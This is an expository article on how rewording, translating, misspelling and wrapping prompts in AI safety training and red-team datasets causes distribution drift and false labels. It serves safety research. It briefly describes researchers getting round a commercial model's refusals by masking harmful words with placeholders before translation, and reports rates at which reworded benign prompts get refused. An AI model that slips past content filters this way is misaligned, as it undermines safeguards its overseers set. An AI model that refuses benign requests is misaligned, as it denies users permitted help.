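# Distribution drift when AI safety training sets are enlarged with reworded and perturbed prompts

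## What prompt augmentation does and what counts as drift

Data augmentation means enlarging a training set with modified copies of its examples, or with synthetic examples based on them. *Data Augmentation in Natural Language Processing* (Bayer, Kaufhold and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case in which researchers made a dataset of handwritten digits nine times larger by randomly distorting the images. A distorted 7 is still a 7, but *Data Augmentation for Neural NLP* (Pluščec and Šnajder, 2023) points out that changing one word can change the meaning of a whole sentence.

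AI safety training sets contain prompts, the messages that people send to a large language model, each with a label such as "harmful" or "benign". To enlarge a training set, developers take an original, called the seed prompt, and reword it, translate it, misspell it or wrap it in a story. The new prompt keeps the seed's label. If the change should leave that label true, it is called label-preserving augmentation. It can fail because the new prompt is unlike any that the finished system will receive, or because the label has become false. Distribution drift is the difference between the augmented prompts and the target distribution, which is the population of prompts on which the system has to work.

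### The datasets and why developers enlarge them

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. It needs benign prompts as well as harmful ones, so that the model does not learn to decline everything. *INSEP* (2026), which describes a way to make refusals harder to remove from a model, started with 1,627 harmful prompts from three public benchmarks. It expanded the set to 5,056 by paraphrasing prompts with a small open model and by translating them into Chinese, Arabic or Japanese and back.

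A safety classifier is a separate model, or a probe on a model's internal activations, that flags harmful prompts or answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained classifiers on prompts that a language model generated from written rules. They created more prompts by translating the originals, paraphrasing them, applying known jailbreaking techniques (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) and combining these methods, on the understanding that these changes "preserve semantic content".

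Red-team test sets are used to evaluate a finished model, not to train it. Testers send the model harmful requests and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) rewrites 440 base requests in 20 ways, including slang, dialect, role play, misspellings and translation. Drift matters here because readers take the attack success rate as an estimate of how the model will behave in use.

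All three need harmful prompts, which are scarce. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts sampled at OpenAI, and hateful threats in 0.017%. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania.

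Real examples of this sort are also private, and *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes recruiting native speakers to write new ones as costly and slow. Language models could write the prompts instead, but they often refuse. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, requested harmful-sounding training prompts from a commercial model, but the model's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests. It then used a program that combines verbs, targets, actions and contexts from lists. *How I Aligned Your Model* got around refusals by replacing the harmful words with placeholders, having a model translate the harmless text that remained, and filling in the placeholders afterwards. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) relied mostly on machine translation, which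 has no safety filter. The choice of method therefore often depends first on what a generator will process, and only then on how natural the result sounds.

### How developers change a prompt

*Data Augmentation Approaches in Natural Language Processing* (Li, Hou and Che, 2021) sorts augmentation methods into three types: paraphrasing, which keeps nearly all of the information; noising, which corrupts the text slightly; and sampling, which generates new text from a learned distribution. Safety datasets mix all three, which can be applied to a benign seed prompt such as "Is it safe to take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day?"

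Character noise is the simplest change. Someone in a hurry might type "Is it safe to take 400 mg of ibuprofrn three tiems a day?" but would not type "Is it skfe to tpke 400 mg of ibuqrofen", because the wrong letters are far from the right ones on a keyboard. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a keyboard-aware typo generator. It replaces letters only with those on neighbouring keys, swaps two letters only if different hands type them, and favours long words. On average, readers judged 10.0 out of 15 of its English sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for a generator that ignored the keyboard, but the keyboard-aware version had no advantage in Arabic.

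Noise can also change a prompt's meaning. If a typo turns 400 mg into 4000 mg, the right answer becomes a warning. Zhao and colleagues therefore keep typos out of numbers, and concede that this makes the noise slightly less realistic. Such choices may affect results a lot. In a mathematics test in *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a language model got 76.5% of problems right with real human typos and 37% with synthetic letter swaps. Part of that gap arose because only the human-typo version left the numerals intact.

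The amount of noise also matters. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) treats a typo probability of about 0.3 per word as closest to authentic user text, and 1.0 as an upper bound. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) uses typos as a controlled stress test and does not claim that they represent natural writing.

Word substitution causes different errors. A thesaurus lists "secure" under "safe", so a program that uses one can produce "Is it secure to take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day?", which nobody would ask. Other programs pick the nearest word in an embedding space, a numerical map in which words from similar contexts lie close together. Li and colleagues cite one that turned "Being late is terrible" into "Being behind are bad". The nearest word to "ibuprofen" may well be another painkiller, and "Is it safe to take 400 mg of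 codeine three times a day?" reads naturally but describes a dangerous overdose. Replacing a word with an antonym or a more specific word usually changes the meaning too.

A language model asked for a paraphrase rarely makes mistakes of that kind. It might write "Could you confirm whether a regimen of 400 mg of ibuprofen three times daily falls within recommended safety limits?" This keeps the meaning but is more formal than what most people would type. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on an open safety classifier, notes that synthetic prompts "look too clean", with uniform grammar and more explicit wording than real ones. A looser paraphrase, such as "How can I take ibuprofen safely?", sounds more natural but omits the dose.

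Back-translation translates a prompt into another language and then back into the original. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) used Russian, German, French and Romanian to make four versions of each training example. The ibuprofen question may come back with its meaning intact, as "Can I take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day without risk?" But the German word "sicher" means both "safe" and "certain", so a weak translator could return "Is it certain to take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day?" Neuwinger and colleagues stress a separate weakness of one-way translation, which changes the language but usually keeps the people, places and organisations of the English original.

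Developers also add context or a persona. An ordinary user might write "My back is killing me, is it safe to take 400 mg of ibuprofen three times a day?", whereas a prompt that begins "As a local member of Generation X, I would like to ask whether..." recites its persona. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which presents a classifier for Southeast Asia, used a model to write prompts in the character of a foreigner or of a local person from one of five generations, the youngest aged 6 to 12. Adding an age can change the answer, because a 400 mg dose meant for an adult may be too much for a six-year-old. Adding a remark about wanting to die would change the label as well. OpenAI warns that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages or buried in an otherwise ordinary conversation, so the same sentence can deserve different labels in different chats.

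Most large datasets combine these changes, and the order in which they are applied matters. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, the program has to turn "you" into "u" before it adds typos, because its dictionary recognises only intact words. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) returned each rewritten prompt to the pool of prompts to be rewritten, so changes accumulated. Each added change raises the risk that the label no longer fits the prompt. Pluščec and Šnajder call the probability that a change preserves the label "safety". If safety is 95% for each change and the errors are independent, the label is still correct after four changes about 81% of the time.

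### Four meanings of drift

Most people notice unnatural wording first. The prompt asks for the same thing as its seed, but in words that no user or attacker would choose. Whether the wording is natural is separate from whether the label still holds. When Moshood and colleagues checked 150 of their rewritten harmful prompts by hand, 134 kept the harmful intent of the seed, but only 99 met their standard for being understandable.

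The second problem is false labels. Label drift is the share of augmented prompts whose inherited label is wrong, and it can be much higher in some subsets than on average. Moshood and colleagues also examined 312 apparent failures, in which automated judges reported that a model had refused the seed and then complied with a rewritten version. Only 88 of those prompts (28.2%) clearly kept the harmful intent, against 89.3% in the general sample. This gap is roughly what one should expect, because a model will answer a prompt that has become harmless. Benign labels can also be wrong. Neuwinger and colleagues made benign versions of harmful prompts by filling the same sentence with safer words, and the safety experts who rated a sample endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones.

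Lost variety means that the new prompts are too similar to their seeds or to one another, so the dataset grows without gaining much. Moshood and colleagues tried several thresholds for how far a rewritten prompt's wording must differ from its seed and from the seed's other versions. The mildest threshold left 11,081 prompts covering all 97 seeds, and the strictest left 205 prompts covering 48 seeds. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 2,500 seeds into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages, with up to 15 harmful variants per seed and language, and found that further paraphrases or fillings added less and less.

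Augmentation can also change the balance of classes or topics. Harmful prompts make up 35% of the *HaloGuard 1.0* dataset and half of the one million queries in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025). These shares are hundreds of times the rates that Markov and colleagues saw for single categories in real use. The change is usually deliberate. For example, *GrandGuard* (2026), a benchmark on chatbot safety for elderly people, asked 60 participants to rate how harmful each type of risk was and weighted the topics by severity rather than frequency.

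Augmenting the classes unequally causes problems when it gives one class a recognisable look. Markov and colleagues warn that a classifier can learn to flag anything of the form "X is hateful". That form is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training set but not in use. One precaution is to treat both classes alike. *WalledEval* (2024) does this for testing by applying similar rewordings to a harmful test set and to XSTest, a set built to reveal needless refusals.

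### Realistic for whom

A safety system has at least two target distributions. Over-refusal, the refusing or blocking of benign requests, depends on what ordinary users send, while missed harm depends largely on what attackers send. The ibuprofen question in Morse code resembles nothing an ordinary user would send, but *SORRY-Bench* includes Morse code among its rewritings because people who attack models do use encodings. Sharma and colleagues therefore measured over-refusal on production traffic, meaning real users' conversations with a deployed system, and missed harm on red-teamers' attempts and held-out jailbreaks.

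The division is imperfect. Messages about suicide, for example, usually come from ordinary users in distress. A separate difficulty is that attackers adapt to whatever defence they meet, so no fixed sample can represent what they will write next year.

Rewording a prompt can lead a model to answer unsafely or to refuse a benign request. Zhou and colleagues gave five models 370 harmful prompts, each in five forms. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the prompts that got a safe answer in their original wording got an unsafe one in some other form. When they did the same with benign prompts from XSTest, 6–18% went from being answered to being refused.

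### Staying close to real prompts, or going beyond them

Some researchers think training prompts should resemble real ones as closely as possible. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets did poorly on OpenAI's production traffic, where prompts were longer and often contained worked examples. Adding a large amount of noisy synthetic data to their well-labelled set made the classifier worse. They preferred to select informative prompts from that traffic and label those. The *HaloGuard 1.0* team worries that a classifier trained on overly clean text will learn the generator's style instead of the safety policy. To address this, the team retrieves a real or benchmark prompt and has the generator write a harmful prompt and a benign counterpart that both match its length, tone and vocabulary.

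The opposing school wants augmentation to cover more kinds of input, because real prompts record only what people have tried so far and a safeguard also has to deal with what they have not tried. Sharma and colleagues augment their data explicitly for diversity and coverage, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) rewrites test prompts in uncommon dialects to reach rare kinds of input. Zhou and colleagues supply the best argument for coverage in testing. On average, a single wording revealed only about 53% of the harmful requests that at least one of their five wordings got a model to answer. However, those wordings are not a sample of what attackers write, and three of the four rewordings came from the same Chinese translation process. Pluščec and Šnajder report a finding from ordinary text classification that should concern those who want augmented prompts to stay realistic. Randomly swapping and deleting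 words, which can break labels, improved models more than careful synonym replacement did.

In practice, nobody holds strictly to either view. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 template sentences that no user would type, such as insults aimed at a black blanket, and their classifier's score for hateful content (the area under its precision-recall curve) rose from 0.417 to 0.551. *HaloGuard 1.0* combines its realistic styles with a grid of request types, levels of detail and formats to fill gaps that real prompts leave. The remaining disagreement is over how much training on unrealistic prompts helps with real ones.

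## Why a change that keeps the label can still mislead training

Training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, over the prompts in the training set. Developers want a low average loss over the prompts the model receives in use. Rewording training prompts changes the first average but not the second, so the two can differ even when every label is right. A short calculation gives an upper bound on the difference.

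### A limit on the gap

The same seed prompt can come out of a rewriting program differently each time, so it makes sense to treat the program as a random map. Write T(x′|x) for the probability that it turns seed x into new prompt x′. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, use this notation for any augmentation that leaves labels alone. If seeds follow a distribution p, the new prompts follow a distribution q:

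q(x′) = Σ T(x′|x) p(x), summed over all seeds x.

Suppose 80% of the prompts in a population have casual wording and 20% have formal wording. A paraphraser turns half of the casual prompts into formal ones, so the result is 40% casual and 60% formal. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Here the event is "the wording is casual", and its probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the distance is 0.4.

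Suppose for now that the seeds are a fair sample of the target distribution, so that p also describes use. Let ℓ(x) be the model's loss on prompt x, and let it lie between −M and M. The difference in expected loss is

E_q[ℓ] − E_p[ℓ] = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) ℓ(x).

Some prompts are more common under q than under p, and others are less common. Because both distributions add up to 1, the probability that the first group gains equals the probability that the second group loses, and each amount equals the total variation distance, TV(p, q). The worst case is a loss of M on everything gained and −M on everything lost, or the reverse. Therefore

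|E_q[ℓ] − E_p[ℓ]| ≤ 2M · TV(p, q).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its range is 1 instead of 2M, and the limit is TV(p, q). In the example, error rates before and after paraphrasing can differ by at most 40 percentage points. A model that gets every formal prompt right and every casual one wrong reaches that limit, with 80% errors on the original prompts and 40% on the paraphrased ones. A developer who tests it on the paraphrased prompts would see half the error rate that users do.

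Developers usually keep the seeds and add the new prompts to them. If augmented prompts make up a share a of the training set, the training distribution is (1 − a)p + aq. Subtracting p leaves a(q − p), so the distance from p shrinks to a · TV(p, q). The reduction is often modest because a is often large. For the harmful prompts in *INSEP*, a is about 0.68.

The same product of share, M and distance appears in a bound from *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (Zheng, Wu and Li, 2023) for classifiers trained partly on a generative model's output. The other terms in the bound shrink towards zero as the developer generates more examples, but this product does not. Generating ten more paraphrases per seed will reduce random noise, but it will not correct for a paraphraser that writes too formally.

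### Why the limit is loose, and what it leaves out

For text, the limit is often useless. Suppose a program begins every prompt with a persona sentence that no user would type. A prompt begins with this sentence with probability 1 under q and 0 under p, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The limit is then 2M, which holds for any two distributions. Yet a model whose output doesn't depend on the sentence has the same loss on both sets.

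*Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two bell-shaped clouds of points and a classifier that draws a line between them. Sliding the clouds along the line changes the statistical distance between the old data and the new but not the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy changes only when points move towards the line or across it.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, object that total variation takes the largest difference over all events, although only events on which the model can make errors matter. They also object that no finite sample is enough to estimate it accurately for arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a distance that considers only sets of inputs on which two models of the chosen type could disagree. This distance is never larger than total variation and can be estimated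 from unlabelled examples.

The limit also assumes correct labels. If a share r of the augmented prompts has a false label, the measured loss on those prompts can be off by as much as 2M each. With a share a of augmented prompts in the training set, the full limit becomes

2M · a · (TV(p, q) + r).

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2* from a course at Columbia University, distinguishes the same two parts as "covariate shift" (the inputs change) and "posterior drift" (the rule that links inputs to labels changes). The distinction is useful because the two need different remedies: more natural wording can reduce covariate shift but will not correct a wrong label.

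Zheng and Teng argue that the two problems compete for the same allowance. In their analysis of gradient descent, the share of wrong labels that training can tolerate is at most

(ε − σ · D) / (σ · L),

where ε is the error that the developer will accept, σ is how steeply the loss can change, D is the average distance between a seed and its augmented version, and L is the average size of a label error. Without augmentation D is zero, so any augmentation lowers the tolerance. They conclude that augmentation amplifies uncertainty and makes models generalise worse.

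That conclusion goes further than the mathematics, and Zheng and Teng warn that their proofs may contain minor errors. A higher limit on the error does not mean a higher error. D also counts every departure from the seed as damage, even if the new prompt is exactly what users type. Zheng and Teng also cite image experiments by Pereira and colleagues in which augmentation substantially improved accuracy with 80% of the labels wrong, but those errors were unrelated to what each image showed. Where the errors did depend on the content, augmentation helped little and sometimes hurt. Rewording mostly produces errors that depend on the content, since the label becomes false because the content has changed.

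The other omission is seeds that do not represent the target distribution. Their distance from the target adds to the distance between seeds and augmented prompts. Suppose 5% of the harmful prompts in use concern a topic that no seed covers, and rewording never changes the topic. The total variation distance to the target is then at least 0.05, however many versions the developer makes. Zheng and Teng therefore count a seed and all its versions as one example when they calculate how much a model can learn. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2M limit to a training method that generates new harmful prompts because small fixed sets cover natural language poorly.

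### What averaging over versions gains and costs

Augmentation often works despite the errors described so far, and Chen, Dobriban and Lee gave an explanation based on groups. A group, such as the rotations of an image, is a set of changes in which every change can be undone and any two combine into another change in the set. All the versions of an input that these changes produce form its orbit. Invariance is exact when the changes alter neither the label nor how common each input is.

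*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) restates the main result in terms of variance. The loss varies both between orbits and among the versions within each orbit. Averaging over each orbit removes all of the within-orbit variance. Under exact invariance, this makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value.

An example shows how this works and what happens when invariance is only approximate. Users make two requests equally often, each in a casual or formal wording. A model has these losses:

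| | Casual wording | Formal wording |
|---|---|---|
| Request A | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Request B | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If both wordings are equally common, the true average loss is 0.4. The loss on one randomly chosen prompt has a variance of 0.05, of which 0.04 comes from the wording and 0.01 from the request. A developer who adds the missing wording of every seed and averages the loss over both wordings removes the 0.04 of variance due to wording, while the expected result remains 0.4.

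If users instead choose the casual wording 60% of the time, the true average loss falls to 0.36, but the developer's equal mixture still gives 0.4. That bias of 0.04 adds 0.0016 to the mean squared error, regardless of the number of seeds. With n seeds, the mean squared error is 0.0484/n without augmentation and 0.01/n + 0.0016 with it. The two are equal at 24 seeds. With 10 seeds, augmentation cuts the error almost in half, and with 100 it makes the error more than three times as large.

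Larger studies show a similar pattern. Zheng and colleagues found that adding images from a generative model greatly improved a classifier when the training set was small and the classifier was overfitting (memorising its examples). When they used standard changes such as flips to imitate a large training set, the generated images did not clearly help and sometimes made the classifier worse. *WeMix* (2020) proves that if augmentation introduces enough bias, training on augmented data can produce a worse model than training on the original data alone, even when the labels are preserved. Augmentation should therefore be most useful for rare harms, for which developers have few real prompts, and riskier for common ones.

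Text does not fit the group account exactly, because nobody can reliably undo a paraphrase and the versions of a request are rarely equally common. For known symmetries, however, *Data Augmentation* (2026) proves that a small random selection of the changes gives the full statistical benefit, although making a model exactly invariant requires all of them. If rewordings behave similarly, a few varied ones per seed should bring most of the gain. Neuwinger and colleagues observed that further paraphrases added less and less, which is at least consistent with this.

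### Rewording one class more than the other

Even if every rewording is perfect, a change in the share of harmful prompts can change the outcome of training. If a set has 1,000 harmful prompts and 9,000 benign ones, adding ten rewordings of each harmful prompt brings the harmful total to 11,000 and raises the harmful share from 10% to 55%. The total variation distance between the original and enlarged sets is then at least 0.45, because the probability of drawing a harmful prompt has changed by that amount.

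Enlarging the set raised the prior odds, meaning the odds that a prompt is harmful before anyone reads it, from 1:9 to 11:9, an 11-fold increase. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading the prompt are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such a text occurs among harmful prompts than among benign ones. A classifier that fits the enlarged set correctly therefore gives every prompt odds 11 times too high for the original mix. A text that is equally common among harmful and benign prompts scores 55% instead of 10%. A prompt with an 8.3% chance of being harmful in the original mix scores 50%, which is enough to block it at the usual cut-off.

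Production traffic differs even more from the training set. If 1% of real prompts are harmful, the prior odds that a prompt is harmful are 1 to 99 in production and 121 times higher in the training set. A score of 99% then corresponds to a true probability of about 45%, so more than half of the prompts with that score are benign.

Developers still have good reason to raise the harmful share, because on traffic with 1% harmful prompts, a classifier that flags nothing is right 99% of the time. If the distortion is uniform, it is also easy to correct. The developer knows the factor and can divide the odds by it, move the cut-off or reweight the examples.

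Uneven rewording within a class is harder to notice. If half of the harmful seeds get ten rewordings and the rest get none, each seed in the first half counts 11 times as much as each seed in the second. Filters can cause this by accident. For example, Moshood and colleagues' strictest threshold removed every rewording of about half of their seeds.

### Wrappers that give the label away

Unequal augmentation can also create a shortcut. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how one correctly labelled example can do this.

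Their model predicts a number by multiplying each of three features by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the true weights of the first two features are 1 and 0. The only original training example contains the third feature alone, so it gives no information about the first two weights. Training chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, which sets both to 0. Suppose an example is then added in which the first two features appear together, with its correct value of 1. The smallest weights that fit are now ½ and ½. The first weight is closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If the second feature varies enough in use, the model's error on ordinary inputs goes up. When the two features are uncorrelated, this happens if the second has more than three times the variance of the first.

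The first feature could stand for a dangerous request and the second for a role-play frame. The added example is then a dangerous request inside a role play, and the model splits the weight between the two features. If role play is common among ordinary users, this mistake causes many errors. Adding a plain dangerous request or a benign role play would correct the weights, and Raghunathan and colleagues prove that augmentation is safe in this setting once the examples cover every direction in which the features can vary.

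The error can be much larger in a realistic dataset. Suppose a developer puts a persona wrapper on 80% of the harmful training prompts and 2% of the benign ones, giving the wrapper a likelihood ratio of 40. In use, suppose 1% of prompts are harmful and the wrapper is equally common in both classes. The wrapper should then leave the prior odds of 1 to 99 unchanged, but a classifier that relies on it multiplies them by 40. The resulting odds of 40 to 99 give a benign role-play request a 29% chance of being harmful, when the right answer is 1%. If the classifier also keeps the prior odds of 11 to 9 from the enlarged set above, its estimate is 98%.

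The shortcut also causes the classifier to miss some harmful prompts. The wrapper is missing from 20% of the harmful training prompts and 98% of the benign ones, so its absence cuts the odds of harm by a factor of almost five. If the content of a plain request would justify a 50% estimate of harm on its own, the classifier gives it 17%. Over-refusal and missed harm both rise, and a test set with the same pattern of wrappers would not reveal either problem.

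These figures are based on the assumption that the wrapper and the request are independent evidence. A classifier that could always recognise a harmful request would gain nothing from the wrapper, so the shortcut should do the most damage to weak classifiers and on ambiguous requests.

Wrapping both classes equally, for example by augmenting harmful and benign prompts in pairs, lowers the wrapper's likelihood ratio in the training set to 1. But if attackers use the wrapper more often than ordinary users, this removes a useful signal. If 8% of harmful prompts and 2% of benign ones have the wrapper in deployment, the correct likelihood ratio is 4, and the estimated probability that a wrapped prompt is harmful should be 3.9% rather than the base rate of 1%.

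In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) study this loss of information. For example, rotating images at random makes the digits 6 and 9 hard to tell apart and removes the information that coffee mugs usually appear upright in photographs. The paper shows for linear regression that augmentation can hurt even if the true answer does not depend on the transformation. This happens when a feature that the transformation scrambles is strongly correlated with one that determines the answer. In their analysis, augmentation always helps models with fewer parameters than training examples, but it can hurt models with more parameters than examples. Language models trained on a few thousand prompts have far more parameters than examples, although linear regression is only a rough approximation of them.

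### When unrealistic prompts should help

Training prompts don't necessarily have to look real. If the same rule links prompts to labels for realistic and unrealistic prompts, and the model can learn the right answers for both, then the model that is best on the mixture is also best on each kind. Changing the proportions affects how much training the model gets on each kind of prompt, but it doesn't change the right answers.

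Ben-David and colleagues express this condition as a number, λ, which is the lowest combined error that any single model of the chosen type can achieve on the training and target distributions. Their upper limit on the target error is the training error plus half of their restricted distance plus λ, with an added term for finite samples. If λ is large, no model of that type does well on both distributions, and low training error doesn't guarantee low target error. A linear probe used as a safety classifier can draw only simple boundaries, which tends to make the restricted distance smaller but λ larger. A large fine-tuned model can more easily handle both ordinary questions and Morse code.

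Experiments with images show that training on very unrealistic data can help. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A normally trained model lost more than 15 percentage points of accuracy on images altered by some of these augmentations, such as rotating half of the images by 45 degrees or blanking out a square patch. Yet training on those altered images raised accuracy on ordinary test images by more than 2 points, from a baseline of 89.7%. When the researchers varied how often they rotated training images by 60 degrees, accuracy peaked at an intermediate rate.

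In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments on the same photographs, training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised accuracy on ordinary ones slightly, from 94.6% to 95.1%. Training on tiny worst-case changes to the pixels raised accuracy under attack from 0.8% to 45.8% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. People can still recognise pictures altered in this way, so the labels still hold and a model that does well on both kinds of image should exist, but the training set had too few examples for training to find it. The loss of ordinary accuracy shrank as the training set grew, and adding 500,000 unlabelled images, which a normally trained model labelled, brought ordinary accuracy back up to 91.8%.

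*Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) analyses augmentations that change something the correct answer depends on while the example keeps its old answer. Ordinary training on such examples leaves a bias that remains even with unlimited data. The equivalent in a safety dataset is a harmful request that has become benign through rewording but is still labelled harmful. Each copy teaches the model to refuse something benign. If the reworded request is strange but still harmful, its label is correct, and a capable model can learn from it given enough other examples.

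## How drift is measured

Developers have to estimate from samples how far their augmented prompts are from real ones and how many labels carried over from the original prompts have become false. Some methods compare wording, some record how a model performs on the new prompts, and some have people or models read them. The results often disagree because the methods detect different kinds of drift.

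### Why every measure needs real prompts

Estimating drift requires samples of both augmented and real prompts. Real prompts are harder to get, so many developers compare the augmented prompts with their seeds instead. That comparison can show how much a program changed each seed, but not whether the seed was realistic. A word-for-word copy of the stilted Generation X question quoted earlier would get a perfect similarity score, even though it is as unlike a real prompt as the original.

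Measures of naturalness cannot detect false labels because they do not take the safety labels into account. Swapping "harmful" and "benign" throughout a dataset would not change its perplexity, its embedding distances or any rating of how natural the prompts sound. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, found that naturalness and label accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Annotators ranked political prompts made from templates as the least realistic, yet correctly identified the intended topic of all of them. They ranked prompts written by a language model about level with real ones, but identified the intended topic of only 92%.

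The reference sample also has to come from the right population, which is ordinary users for over-refusal and attackers for missed harm. Public chat logs are convenient but can be badly out of date. Chalkidis found only four prompts in them about a recent conflict involving Iran, and does not treat the logs as representative of real traffic. Companies' own production traffic is a better source, except for rare harms. Markov and colleagues reported a 0.04% rate of self-harm prompts, at which a random sample of 10,000 would contain about four.

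### Affinity and Diversity

Affinity measures how much an augmentation changes the accuracy of a model trained without it. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, who introduced the measure, train a model on clean data and apply the augmentation once to every example in a validation set. Affinity is the model's accuracy on the augmented set minus its accuracy on the clean one. If accuracy falls from 94% to 88%, the affinity is −6 percentage points. For a safety classifier, accuracy is the share of prompts it labels correctly. For a model with refusal training, it could be the share of prompts the model handles correctly, by refusing harmful ones and answering benign ones.

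An affinity of −6 can have several causes. In a validation set that is half harmful and half benign, accuracy may have fallen by 6 points on both halves, or by 12 points on the harmful half alone, which would point to a much more specific problem. It is also possible that the model performs as well as before. Suppose it still judges 94% of the prompts correctly, but rewording has made 6.8% of the inherited labels false. If its mistakes are unrelated to the false labels, its measured accuracy drops to 88%. Affinity therefore depends on the labels, but it cannot distinguish model errors from labeling errors.

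Diversity is measured as the final training loss of a model trained on the augmented data, on the assumption that varied data are harder to fit. Two alternative measures, the time a model needs to reach a given training accuracy and the entropy of the augmentation's output, correlated well with final training loss. A program that picks one of four rewordings with equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits, which a developer can calculate without training a model.

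False labels also inflate Diversity. If 5% of labels are wrong at random and the model does not memorise them, its average loss cannot fall below about 0.20 (in natural-log units), even if it classifies every prompt correctly. With correct labels, the loss could approach zero. A developer who looked only at the loss might mistake the labelling errors for variety.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10 and 223 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Neither Affinity nor Diversity alone predicted which augmentations would improve accuracy, which fits the earlier finding that some strongly altered images made good training data. The two measures together predicted this better. Among augmentations with similar Diversity, those with higher Affinity generally gave better models, and among those with similar Affinity, higher Diversity generally did the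 same. This helps explain why augmentations work but doesn't make choosing one easier, because computing Diversity requires training a model with the augmentation, and the developer could then simply test that model's accuracy.

In *DivAug*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) propose a measure that needs neither labels nor a finished training run. They feed several versions of one input to a model and calculate how much its output probabilities vary. If a classifier gives three rewordings of a prompt harm scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the variance is 0.08. In their image experiments, higher variance was associated with larger gains in accuracy. For a prompt, however, a score of 0.3 might mean that the rewording caused the classifier to miss a harmful request or that it made the request harmless.

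All of these results come from images. Researchers who applied the idea to text have mostly redefined the terms, so their findings do not directly confirm or refute the original ones. In *Diversity-Oriented Data Augmentation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use embeddings of whole texts instead of single words. They define affinity as 1 divided by the average distance that the centre of each class moves when the augmented texts are added. If the centres move by 0.5 on average, affinity is 2. But if half of the new prompts become more formal and half more casual, the centre does not move, so this measure can miss large changes.

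A method can also get a misleadingly high affinity score because of how affinity is computed. In one comparison, the highest score went to a method that masks words and has the language model BERT fill the gaps. The researchers attribute this to their use of BERT's own embeddings to compute affinity.

Their own method trains a paraphraser to prefer rewordings far from the original. Across 12 text datasets, it ranked first on diversity and raised accuracy by an average of 10.5%, compared with 6.8% for the runner-up. Diversity probably explains only part of the gain in accuracy, because the method also chooses which examples to paraphrase. On one inference dataset, a model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 61.1% without the diversity steps, but to 51.9% when the researchers chose the examples at random.

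*Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) scores closeness and coverage separately. Fidelity is based on the average distance from each new text to its nearest neighbour in a reference set. Diversity is based on the extra distance the new texts would have to move to match how the whole reference set is spread out. Both scores fall as these distances grow. Suppose the nearest neighbours are 0.2 away on average, in units of the typical distance between two reference texts, and matching the whole set would take an average move of 0.7. Fidelity is then e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and diversity is e^(−(0.7 − 0.2)), or 0.61.

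Researchers built seven sets of school mathematics problems by having a model rewrite between 0.1% and 10% of an original collection, with more rewrites per seed when there were fewer seeds. Diversity correlated almost perfectly with the accuracy of models trained on these sets (r = 0.97), while fidelity had no statistically significant correlation with it (r = −0.67). This is good evidence that many rewordings of a few seeds are a poor substitute for more seeds. The experiment varied diversity on purpose and kept fidelity roughly constant, so it is only weak evidence that fidelity doesn't matter. The researchers also chose a synthetic reference set so that differences in style would not obscure differences in the problems, but measuring drift requires seeing those differences in style.

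*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026) reports the least encouraging result for diversity. It compares 11 augmentation methods on seven text datasets. The share of unique texts in the augmented data barely predicted a classifier's score (r = −0.17). Breadth of vocabulary was a somewhat better predictor (r = 0.51), and longer texts were associated with lower scores (r = −0.34). A method that repeats real training examples from underrepresented classes was among the best on six of the seven datasets, although only about 60% of its texts were unique. Six language-model methods won 2 of 42 comparisons against this method, tied 16 and lost 24.

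Those comparisons used 5,000 training examples. On one emotion dataset with 1,000 examples or fewer, a language-model method slightly outperformed the repeated examples, though by less than the variation between runs. Safety developers often have that few examples of a rare harm, so the main result may not apply to them.

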